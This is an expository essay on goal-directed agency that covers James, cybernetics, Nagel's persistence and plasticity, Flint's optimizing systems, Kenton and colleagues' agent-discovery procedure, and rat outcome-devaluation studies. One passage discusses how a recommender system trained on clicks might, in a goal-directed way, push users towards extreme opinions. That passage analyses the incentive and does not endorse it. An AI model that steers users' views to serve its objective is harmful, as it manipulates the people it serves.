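# Goal-directed agency: how goals and means are related, and whether intelligence requires them to correspond

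## Goals, means and what it is for them to correspond

A goal-directed system does things because they serve some end. People and animals are the usual examples. Firms and some computer programs also seem to be goal-directed, while falling stones do not. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have long tried to say what makes a system goal-directed, and most of their answers involve a relation between the system's goals and what it does to achieve them.

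### James's test for the presence of mind

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, reprinted 1918), approached the relation between goals and means by contrasting iron filings with Romeo. Iron filings near a magnet fly to it and stick. If someone covers the poles with a card, the filings press against the card forever and never pass round its edge to the magnet. Romeo also moves towards Juliet in a straight line when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall there, he climbs over it or finds some other way to reach her instead of staying pressed against it. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet depends on accidents, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and can change his path indefinitely.

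James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, although a slight sideways drift at the start would have freed them. A live frog in the same position swims up for air, meets the glass, and searches about until it goes back down and out under the rim. James concluded that pursuing future ends and choosing means to them is the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

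A useful result is not enough to pass this test. Plants grow and animals digest, and both benefit, but most people attribute these processes to automatic mechanisms. The physiologists of James's day also looked for the same result after a change in the machinery that produced it. Their standard example was a headless frog. When acid irritates its right knee, the frog wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes, two of the writers James discusses, took this as a sign of purpose, since a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other when the first is empty.

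James reported their reasoning without vouching for it, and soon raised a difficulty with judging acts by how they appear. A man hears the call of "All aboard!" and runs for his train. He stumbles and throws out his hands, and a cinder makes his eye water. The running is voluntary, the tears are a reflex, and the movement of the hands is somewhere in between. All these acts suit their ends, so an onlooker who cannot perceive the man's consciousness may be unable to tell which of them he meant to do.

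### The terms, with a mouse and some cheese

AI researchers often use a simpler example than Romeo. A mouse stands in the middle of a short row of squares, with cheese at one end, and can go left or right. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) both introduce their accounts of agency with versions of this example. *Discovering Agents* adds ice, so the mouse may choose one side and slip to the other.

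A goal is a state or outcome towards which a system directs its behaviour. For the mouse the obvious candidate is having the cheese. Means are the actions, or series of actions, that bring a goal about or that a system takes in order to bring it about. Going left is a means to the cheese when the cheese lies on the left. In ordinary speech "means" often refers to tools or resources, but philosophers usually have actions and intentions in mind, and they use the word broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several ways in which a means can help to bring about an end:

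- It can cause the end, as flicking a switch lights a room.
- It can make up part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata.
- It can meet a precondition, as registering for a conference does for attending it.
- It can remove a threat, as vaccination does for someone who hopes to finish the school year.

A means need not guarantee its end either. Going left is still a means to the cheese when there is ice on the floor.

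A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes final goals as purposes. If the mouse heads for the left-hand square only because the cheese is there, being in that square is an instrumental goal. Eating the cheese may be an instrumental goal too. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether it might fall under a larger goal of staving off hunger.

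In formal work, a policy describes what the mouse does by giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Go towards the smell of cheese", "always go left" and tossing a coin are all policies. A utility function describes what the mouse is after by assigning a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the mouse prefers. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the preferences it represents. So although Kenton and colleagues score the failure to get the cheese differently from MacDermott and colleagues, both describe a mouse with the same preference.

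Because of the ice, the mouse's choice of direction does not determine where it ends up. Theorists therefore compare policies by their expected utility. To calculate the expected utility of a policy π, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the policy leads to it, and add up the results. This gives EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o), where the sum is over all possible outcomes o and U is the utility function. A policy is optimal if no other policy available to the mouse has a higher expected utility.

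None of this describes what goes on inside the mouse. A world model is information inside a system that lets it predict what its actions would lead to. One mouse might follow a bare rule, turning towards whichever side smells of cheese. Another might hold a map of the squares and work out that a step to the left would bring it to the cheese. The two could share a policy and behave alike every day, although only the second uses a world model. AI researchers draw a similar line between designs. In their survey of how researchers define and test agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, contrast "deliberative" systems, which reason over an internal symbolic representation of their surroundings, with "reactive" ones, which have only rules linking conditions to actions. (A world model need not be symbolic, so the two distinctions do not match exactly.)

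Goal-directedness is the property of behaving for the sake of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, so a mouse that usually heads for the cheese is less goal-directed than one that always does, but more so than one that wanders at random. Capability is what a system can do when it fully applies itself, which may differ from what it does in a given task. A healthy mouse that ignores the cheese is still capable of getting it, and a mouse too weak to walk may want it badly. Rajcic and Søgaard make it one of their first requirements for any measure of goal-directedness that it separate having a goal from being able to reach it.

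### Three readings of correspondence

Goals and means correspond when what a system does suits its goal. This can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse because they all hold in a case like Romeo's, though in less fortunate cases some hold without the others. First, climbing the wall does get Romeo to Juliet. Second, he climbs because he thinks it will. Third, if he believed there was no other way to reach her, it would be irrational for him to keep intending to reach her while refusing to climb.

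On the success reading, means correspond to a goal when they in fact tend to bring it about. An action can meet this standard by luck alone. Suppose a mouse that has lost its sense of smell picks a side at random and goes left, where the cheese is. Going left is the right thing to do for a mouse that wants that cheese. But although the mouse may be moving in order to find food, it goes left rather than right for no reason connected with the cheese. Going right would not have been irrational either, since the mouse had no idea which side was better. Kenton and colleagues give a starker example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody supposes that it is trying to do so.

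On the guidance reading, goals and means correspond when the system takes the means because they lead to the goal, or because it believes they do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that she takes to be gin but that contains petrol. Her goal and her belief together explain what she does, although it will not get her a gin and tonic. If there is a second bottle on the shelf that she also takes to be gin, she does not regard the first as necessary and could leave it alone without being irrational. Her goal and belief still guide her when she pours from the first bottle, even though she fails and reason did not require this particular act. A mouse misled by a smell drifting from the wrong side would be in much the same position.

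This reading has a long history in the philosophy of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson followed Aristotle in holding that someone who acts for a reason acts in a way that a short practical argument can justify. One premise typically gives the agent's goal, and another gives the agent's view of how to attain it.

On the requirement reading, an agent with a goal ought to take the necessary means, and is irrational if it neither does so nor gives up the goal. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking but takes no means to that end. If this smoker believes that quitting depends on forming a firm intention to stop buying cigarettes, but never forms it, the smoker's behaviour does not tend to bring about the goal and the goal does not guide it, so both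 success and guidance are absent. The requirement still applies, and it makes the smoker open to criticism, which the smoker could escape by either forming the intention or dropping the plan to quit.

So correspondence in the third sense is a standard that can apply to an agent who fails to meet it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, count many central examples of irrationality as failures of this kind, in which a person's own mental states do not cohere with one another. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observes that most philosophers find it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have not said what this requirement rests on. The example has to involve a person because it is doubtful that the requirement applies to a mouse.

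The literature has no single name for the idea that goals and means must suit each other. James wrote of "appropriateness". Philosophers of practical reason speak of instrumental rationality or means-end coherence, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* also uses the phrase "the suitable coordination of means and ends". AI researchers tend to write about goal-directedness and agency, but Lassiter and Bent report that "agent" still lacks a standard definition in AI. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations, including a system that adapts its behaviour to achieve an objective and one whose behaviour an observer can usefully understand as an attempt to optimise something. "Correspondence" is a convenient word for what these discussions share, but "goal-means correspondence" is not an established term in any of them.

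### What correspondence might be necessary for

Many writers hold that correspondence is necessary, and they differ over what it is necessary for. Their claims fall under three heads:

- A system has a goal only if its means correspond to that goal.
- An observer can justifiably credit a system with a goal only on the strength of such correspondence.
- A system is intelligent only if its means correspond to its goals.

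The claim about having a goal concerns the system itself, whether or not anyone is observing it. Some philosophers defend a version of it, suggesting that instrumental rationality, or some tendency towards it, is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. The claim about observers concerns when they are justified in judging that a system has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues start from a view of this kind, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The claim about intelligence concerns an ability, and whether the claim is true depends partly on whether intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as some definitions say.

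Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Suppose a completely paralysed mouse wants the cheese. If it really has that goal, a system can have a goal without taking any means to it. The claim about observers could still be true, because someone who can only watch the mouse would have no grounds for crediting it with the goal. Conversely, even if nothing counts as a goal unless it shapes what the system does, an observer might find the goal without first checking whether the behaviour fits it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one such attempt, in which researchers train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Dennett's followers may object that having a goal is nothing more than being a system that others can usefully credit with one. On their view, the first two claims are either both true or both false, but realists about mental states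 reject that view.

Intelligence can be distinguished both from having goals and from acting in ways that fit them. A hopeless chess player may plainly want to win. The poor fit between the player's moves and that goal perhaps shows a lack of intelligence at chess, but not a lack of the goal. It might also be that every goal needs some minimal fit with behaviour, while intelligence consists in understanding, which a being could have without pursuing anything much.

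Each claim also depends on what "correspond" means. If having a goal required success, the woman with the petrol would never have wanted a gin and tonic, which is hard to believe. If it required guidance, she would have wanted one, but the smoker who does nothing about quitting would be a harder case. If it required only that the agent fall under a rational requirement, the smoker could have the goal of quitting, and the mouse would be the doubtful case.

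## Goal-directedness as reaching the same end by different routes

James's frog and Romeo can each reach the same end from different starting points, and each finds another way when something blocks the first. An onlooker could see this without knowing anything about their minds. From the 1940s, a number of philosophers, biologists and engineers argued that to be goal-directed is simply to behave like this. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls their position the system-property theory, a name taken from the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

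Much of the theory's appeal is that it covers so many kinds of system. A heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns, much as a falcon does when it chases prey, and a kidney helps to keep the water in the blood at a steady level. The theory can cover all three because it doesn't require conscious desire. It doesn't require the future to act on the past either, since the missile responds to where its target is now. Nor does it depend on a system's history or design. As Tugby explains, a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon may home in on people whom its designer never meant to kill. Whether a system is goal-directed is also easy to test, because an observer can move the prey or block the falcon's path and watch what happens.

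This is the success reading of correspondence from the previous section, but the success must hold across a range of circumstances, so one lucky success is not enough. The rock that blocks a pipe by chance would stay where it was if the water found another way round, and a mouse that always goes left will miss the cheese if someone moves it to the right.

### Negative feedback

The founding paper grew out of research during the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but working on it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

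Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock runs in an orderly way and was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because it does not move towards a final condition.

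The torpedo works by negative feedback: it uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is, then steers to reduce that error. In positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, the returning signal adds to the input and does not correct errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet they also count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to alter it. The two claims are consistent if the snake needs signals only before it strikes.

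Goal-directed behavior can also involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse will be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's.

### Persistence, plasticity and directive correlation

Feedback is one mechanism that produces goal-directed behaviour. R. B. Braithwaite and Nagel tried to describe the behaviour itself, whatever produces it. They relied on two properties, which Tugby defines roughly as follows:

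- **Plasticity:** the system achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** when a disturbance within a certain range threatens the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

Nagel's favourite example, also described in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, was the water content of blood. In mammals it stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back to normal.

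The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff made the idea more exact in 1950 with what he called directive correlation. He noticed that in such cases the response and the circumstances both depend on some earlier condition, and that they vary together in just the way that brings about the goal. Let c be the earlier condition, which can take any value in a set C. Let e(c) be the circumstances that follow from it, r(c) the response, and F(r, e) the result of that response in those circumstances. In simplified form, the response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to a goal G, when

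F(r(c), e(c)) is in G for every c in C, but F(r(c′), e(c)) is not in G when c′ differs from c.

Suppose a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. To stay at 20 °C, it needs 1,000 watts of heating when it is 10 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C. Here c is the weather, e is the outdoor temperature and r is the heater's output. With a good thermostat, the heater supplies the right amount on each day. If the outputs were swapped, the room would settle at 30 °C on the mild day and 10 °C on the cold one. A heater stuck at 1,000 watts would also keep the room at 20 °C on the mild day, but its output would not change with the weather. Directive correlation therefore depends on what would happen in other circumstances, and it can hold even if the weather never changes.

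### The marble and the thermostat

A marble in a bowl also returns to one state after a disturbance. In an idealised case, one equation describes both it and the thermostat:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

For the marble, x is its position and x* is the bottom of the bowl. For the room, x is the temperature and x* is 20 °C. The positive constant k sets how fast each system returns to x*. For this to hold, the marble has to roll through something thick, like honey, and the thermostat has to control cooling as well as heating. Someone who had only a record of x, without units, could not tell which system it came from.

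A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and rolls back if nudged, so it is both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. It is widespread because so many things settle into an equilibrium. Even a room with the heating off drifts back to the outdoor temperature after a fire has warmed it.

Nagel accepted that persistence and plasticity alone would count nearly every process that restores an equilibrium as goal-directed, so he added a condition to exclude such processes. The variables that control the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur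 with any spread of the arms. The two are linked only by how the machine is put together, not by a law of nature.

The thermostat passes this test because if someone cuts the wire between the thermometer and the heater, any room temperature can occur with any heater output. The marble seems to fail it, since its position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, and the two can't be disconnected. So far the condition classifies both cases as Nagel wanted.

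Bedau replies that if we shatter the bowl, the marble no longer returns, so its return depended on how the parts were arranged as well as on laws of nature. A defender of Nagel might answer that a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary independently, whereas a disconnected heater can still heat. But this answer does not work for a ball held in place by a spring. Once the spring is unhooked, its stretch can vary independently of the ball's position, just as with the governor, yet a ball on a spring has no more of a goal than a marble does.

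Nagel's wording leaves unclear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several other versions of the condition and finds a counterexample to each.

| Version of the condition | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It lets in a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
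| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond only to the water in the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | It excludes most goal-directed systems, because in these the two balance |
| The causal link between disturbance and response is not simple and direct | It lets in a pendulum with enough gadgets attached, such as one whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

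Bedau concludes that the marble's movements are not goal-directed because they do no good for anything, not because the system is too simple. If an animal had a marble and bowl in its head as an organ of balance, the marble would move just as before, but its movements would now be good for the animal and form part of a goal-directed system. This account explains many cases well, but it fits less well with a moth that flies into a candle, because the moth seems to be heading for the light although no one benefits. It also gives up much of what made the theory attractive, since an observer would have to decide what is good for a system before deciding whether it has a goal.

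In a 1961 passage quoted by Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he leaves open whether the modern distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis. By 1977 he required only that no *known* law connect the variables. A discovery in physics could therefore stop a system from counting as goal-directed even if the system itself didn't change. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, goes further. Although tadpoles, thermostats and migrating salmon work in very different ways, he suggests that we may group them together only because they all remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

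### Letting the marble in

A different response is to accept the marble and say that it has very little of the property in question. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so after disturbances. A short computer program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections is one example. If someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. (The basin has an edge, however. If the new value is −5, Flint's program settles on the negative root.)

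Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, but not a set of billiard balls, because moving one billiard ball changes where they all come to rest. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. Without the robot, a barrier on the slope would stop the ball. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the new system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The barrier plays the same role as the card over the magnet in James's contrast between the filings and Romeo, but for Flint the difference between the two is one of degree.

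*Defining optimization* also accepts that such simple systems count as optimizers, though uninteresting ones. Nagel had worried that a concept that included them would apply to almost everything and so distinguish nothing. The billiard balls show that this worry is exaggerated. But Flint does not offer the definition as an account of goals, and describes a tree as an optimizing system that is not a goal-directed agent.

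Flint's concept of retargetability separates the marble from the thermostat better than Nagel's condition does. A system is retargetable if a tiny change would make it just as good at reaching a different target. Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 22 °C does this, but no comparably small change will make the marble roll to a new place. Flint uses retargetability only to compare systems. It would be too strict as a requirement for having a goal, since an animal could surely want food even if no small change would make it want something else.

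In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that mechanisms inside a system are not enough to explain its persistence and plasticity, and look for the explanation in a larger field that surrounds it. For example, food spreading through water forms a gradient much larger than a bacterium, so the gradient can direct the bacterium towards the food from wherever it starts or strays to. This helps explain how a system can reach the same end by many routes. However, it does not obviously exclude the marble from being goal-directed, since gravity and the bowl guide it from wherever it starts.

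### Goals that are not there

Other objections concern systems that have a goal but do not fit the pattern. The philosopher Richard Taylor raised one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), a reply to the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined purposeful behaviour by its relation to another object or event, and had said that signals from the goal must direct it. But people look for things that do not exist. If someone searches a house for matches when there are none in it, no signals from matches can direct the search. The same is true of Okasha's example of a salmon heading for a stream that has dried up.

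Israel Scheffler pressed the point in 1959 with a cat crouching at a mousehole. No mouse comes out, and perhaps none lives there. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, but nothing it does ends in catching one. Scheffler also saw that if a goal need not be reached, it becomes hard to say which goal it is. Crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is after a mouse, and it fits many others too. (AI researchers have since proved formal results about how many goals fit one behaviour.)

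One reply is to look at other occasions. Cats that crouch like this have often caught mice, and that may be enough to identify the goal this time. This works for cats, but not for goals that no one has ever achieved, such as turning lead into gold with a philosopher's stone.

A better reply uses counterfactuals, as Sommerhoff's definition already does. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it. Tugby thinks this is the theory's best chance, but doubts that it succeeds. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the owner would offer the cat some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would never catch a mouse, yet it is waiting for one now. We could add "provided that nothing interferes", but we would then have to say what counts as interference. No one can list every possible interference in advance, and if interference is just whatever stops the cat from catching the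 mouse, the claim becomes trivial.

Scheffler's objection to counterfactuals was that they supply too many goals. A cat waiting at a mouse hole would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. It might help to ask what keeps the cat at the hole instead of what it would chase. The cat would probably leave if the smell of mice faded, but removing all the cream from the house would make no difference. This test seems to rule out cream as the goal, but it shifts attention from where the behaviour ends to what causes it. Okasha makes the same shift by advising us to appeal directly to what is inside the system instead of relying on behaviour alone. Okasha adds that people often fit the pattern of reaching the same end by different routes badly. They take up a goal, meet an obstacle and give up, but they still had the goal while they were pursuing it.

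### Systems that keep choosing bad means

Failure is consistent with the theory. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) points out that most acorns end up as food for squirrels and most gazelles escape the lion. If lions always caught their prey, there would be little point in saying that they try to catch it.

A system whose own corrections make it fail every time is a harder case. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots. The light turns it back more strongly, it overshoots further the other way, and the swings grow until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it lifts a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. They treat both the machine and the patient as having a purpose that goes unfulfilled. But on their account purposeful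 behaviour requires negative feedback, and by their own analysis the feedback in these cases has become positive at certain frequencies.

Braithwaite and Nagel identified goals by the outcomes that behaviour reaches, which also risks crediting a system with the wrong goal. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that means to kill but nearly always only wounds. It wounds its prey from many starting points and despite many obstacles, so wounding counts as its goal by the test of persistence and plasticity. Similarly, in a well-known experiment, infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place watch someone hide it in another, and still reach for the old place. Judged by where the reaching ends, they want the old place. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, explain the mistake as a lack of coordination among the infant's goals and patterns of movement. To call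 it a mistake in this way, they have to consider how the reaching fits with the infant's other behaviour.

*Focus*, an essay on goal-directedness in AI, points out that the Go program AlphaGo would consistently lose to its stronger successor, AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that AlphaGo had therefore stopped trying to win. The counterfactual version of the theory can accommodate this, because AlphaGo would beat most other opponents. *Focus* also allows that having a goal may require some minimum competence. If goal-directedness is only a pattern of reaching an end, then having a goal certainly requires some competence, and a player who would lose to every opponent would count as aiming to lose.

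## Means chosen because they lead to the goal

The smell of mice probably keeps Scheffler's cat at the mousehole, and taking away the cream would not make it leave. This explains the cat's behaviour by its causes, as does the guidance reading of correspondence. On that reading, a system has a goal when it acts as it does because acting that way leads to the goal.

### Charles Taylor and Larry Wright

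The philosopher Charles Taylor defended explaining behaviour by its purpose in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), when many psychologists wanted to do without such explanations. On his account, behaviour has a purpose when it occurs because the goal requires it. If a barrier stands between a mouse and some cheese, the mouse goes round it because reaching the cheese requires it. This doesn't make the future act on the past, because it is already true before the mouse moves that going round is the way to get the cheese. *Mistakes in action* (2025) sets a similar standard for biological goals, such as supplying the body's tissues with nutrients: goal-directed actions must occur when, and only when, the goal requires them.

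Often, though, a goal does not require any one action. If the mouse can go round either end of the barrier, it could do without either route, yet it takes one of them to get the cheese. Larry Wright's analysis allows for this. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Wright held that a system does B for the sake of a goal G when:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

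He had already used much the same pattern in *Functions* (1973) to explain what organs are for. Pumping blood is the function of the heart because hearts pump blood and that is why animals have them.

The rock that blocks a pipe by chance tends to reduce the flow of water, but that is not why it is there. Rolling downhill takes the marble to the bottom of the bowl, but that is not why it rolls downhill. If someone tipped the bowl so that the slope led onto the floor, the marble would still roll downhill.

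It is less clear how a tendency can cause anything. A smell moves the mouse, or perhaps a memory of last time. The physiologist Denis Noble argued in 1967 that Taylor's defence of explanation by purpose was incorrect. One difficulty is that whenever an action is the way to a goal, some arrangement of the animal and its surroundings makes it so, and that arrangement seems enough to cause the action. A defender of Wright can agree that the smell causes the mouse to turn, but ask why it does. If the mouse turns towards the smell only because doing so has led to cheese, the tendency is part of the explanation. The mouse should then stop turning that way once the smell no longer leads to cheese.

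### Moving the cheese

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent in this sense, because it would not get any bigger if the pipe were wider.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips on the ice to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chances are therefore:

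- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the mouse goes right. An experimenter then moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two figures swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse passes the test if it switches to the left and fails if it keeps going right, even though both mice behaved the same way until the cheese moved.

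The change has to be large enough to alter which step is better. If p is the probability that the mouse keeps its footing and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, stepping right raises the chance of reaching the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) compared with stepping left. When p is 0.75, changing q from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts this advantage from 0.4 to 0.2, but stepping right is still better, so a mouse that keeps doing it has not failed the test. The experimenter could also change the ice. If p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slips, so stepping left is more likely to take it to the right. A mouse that steps towards the smell of cheese by reflex would pass when the cheese moved but fail here.

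### How the discovery procedure works

Kenton and colleagues also describe how to run such tests on a system when nobody knows its goal, or even whether it is an agent. They use two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe a single trial: which way the mouse steps, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. Here the mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual whereabouts of the cheese. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes its position but not its rule. Salting the ice for a series of trials changes a mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to adapt.

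In many physical systems, changing one mechanism does not change the others. For instance, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. But the mouse's rule depends on the ice and on where the cheese is, and the procedure tests for this kind of dependence.

The procedure takes in experimental data, which show how each variable behaves when experimenters hold all the others fixed except one, and vary that one. From these data an algorithm draws a graph, with an arrow wherever changing one variable changes another. It then uses two further tests to work out what the system cares about for its own sake:

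- Experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to the cheese.
- Experimenters make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. An agent now has no reason to adjust to the whereabouts of the cheese, so a mouse that still turns towards it is only reacting.

A second algorithm converts the result into a diagram that shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities (the things the system is trying to affect), and which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

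Researchers still have to choose the variables. If they leave out the cheese, the diagram will show the mouse's position as its utility. The proof that the diagram is correct also assumes that agents choose the best available policy no matter what the experimenters change. The diagram shows what an agent cares about, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it. A mouse that hated cheese would have the same diagram, because it would also switch sides when the cheese moved.

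The procedure can help distinguish influence a system merely happens to have from influence it exerts in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers had proposed training recommender systems on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on actual clicks. They hoped to remove any incentive to push people towards extreme opinions, which make clicks easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on how engineers build the model. If they build it from past data about users, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the predicted clicks, and training would produce a different policy. By the test of adaptation, the system would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

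### Thermostats and trained policies

The thermostat counted as goal-directed on the theory of persistence and plasticity, but it fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

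They draw the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The policy stops changing once training ends, so if its actions begin to have different effects, it carries on as before, even though retraining would produce a different policy. They therefore attribute the agency to the training process.

This fits the idea that simple systems owe their goals to whatever made them, but it makes the answer depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A plumber who chose the rock to block the pipe would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. They pass because of how the plumber chooses, which gives no reason to think that the rock is trying to do anything.

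A frozen policy can also behave flexibly if it receives information about what has changed. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat, but say a language model shows a form of adaptation when it adjusts its responses to the conversation so far, even though its parameters stay the same. A model that switches tools after reading that one has stopped working has therefore adapted its means without retraining. Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy in means, as distinct from the ability to generate one's own goals.

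### What a rat knows about a lever

Psychologists ran experiments like this on animals long before anyone proposed them for AI. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the rats had worked for sucrose pellets, and that the first group's aversion came from eating the pellets and then falling ill after an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked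 for pressed less than the others.

Later tests showed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so illness in general does not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

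This procedure, called outcome devaluation, changes how much an animal wants the outcome. Another procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome as attractive as ever but makes the action pointless, which is closer to changing the ice under the mouse. In the experiment in *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, rats had one lever for chocolate pellets and another for grain pellets, and on average one press in twenty paid off. The experimenters then began to give away one of the two kinds of pellet. In every second without a press, there was a 5% chance that a free one would arrive. One in twenty is also 5%, so for a rat that pressed about once a second, the lever for that kind of pellet no longer made any difference:

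P(pellet | press) − P(pellet | no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

The other lever was still worth pressing, because a rat got that lever's pellets only by pressing it. Training continued like this for four or five days, with a daily 20-minute session on each lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that, in experiments of this type, animals become less likely to perform an action once its outcome arrives whether or not they perform it.

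### From action to habit

A rat that has had enough practice pressing a lever for food may keep pressing even when it would refuse to eat the food. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the outcome loses its value, and habitual if it does not. According to the usual explanation, a rat acting towards a goal has linked the response to its outcome, whereas a rat with a habit has linked the response to the situation, so the cage or the lever sets off the pressing and the food plays no part.

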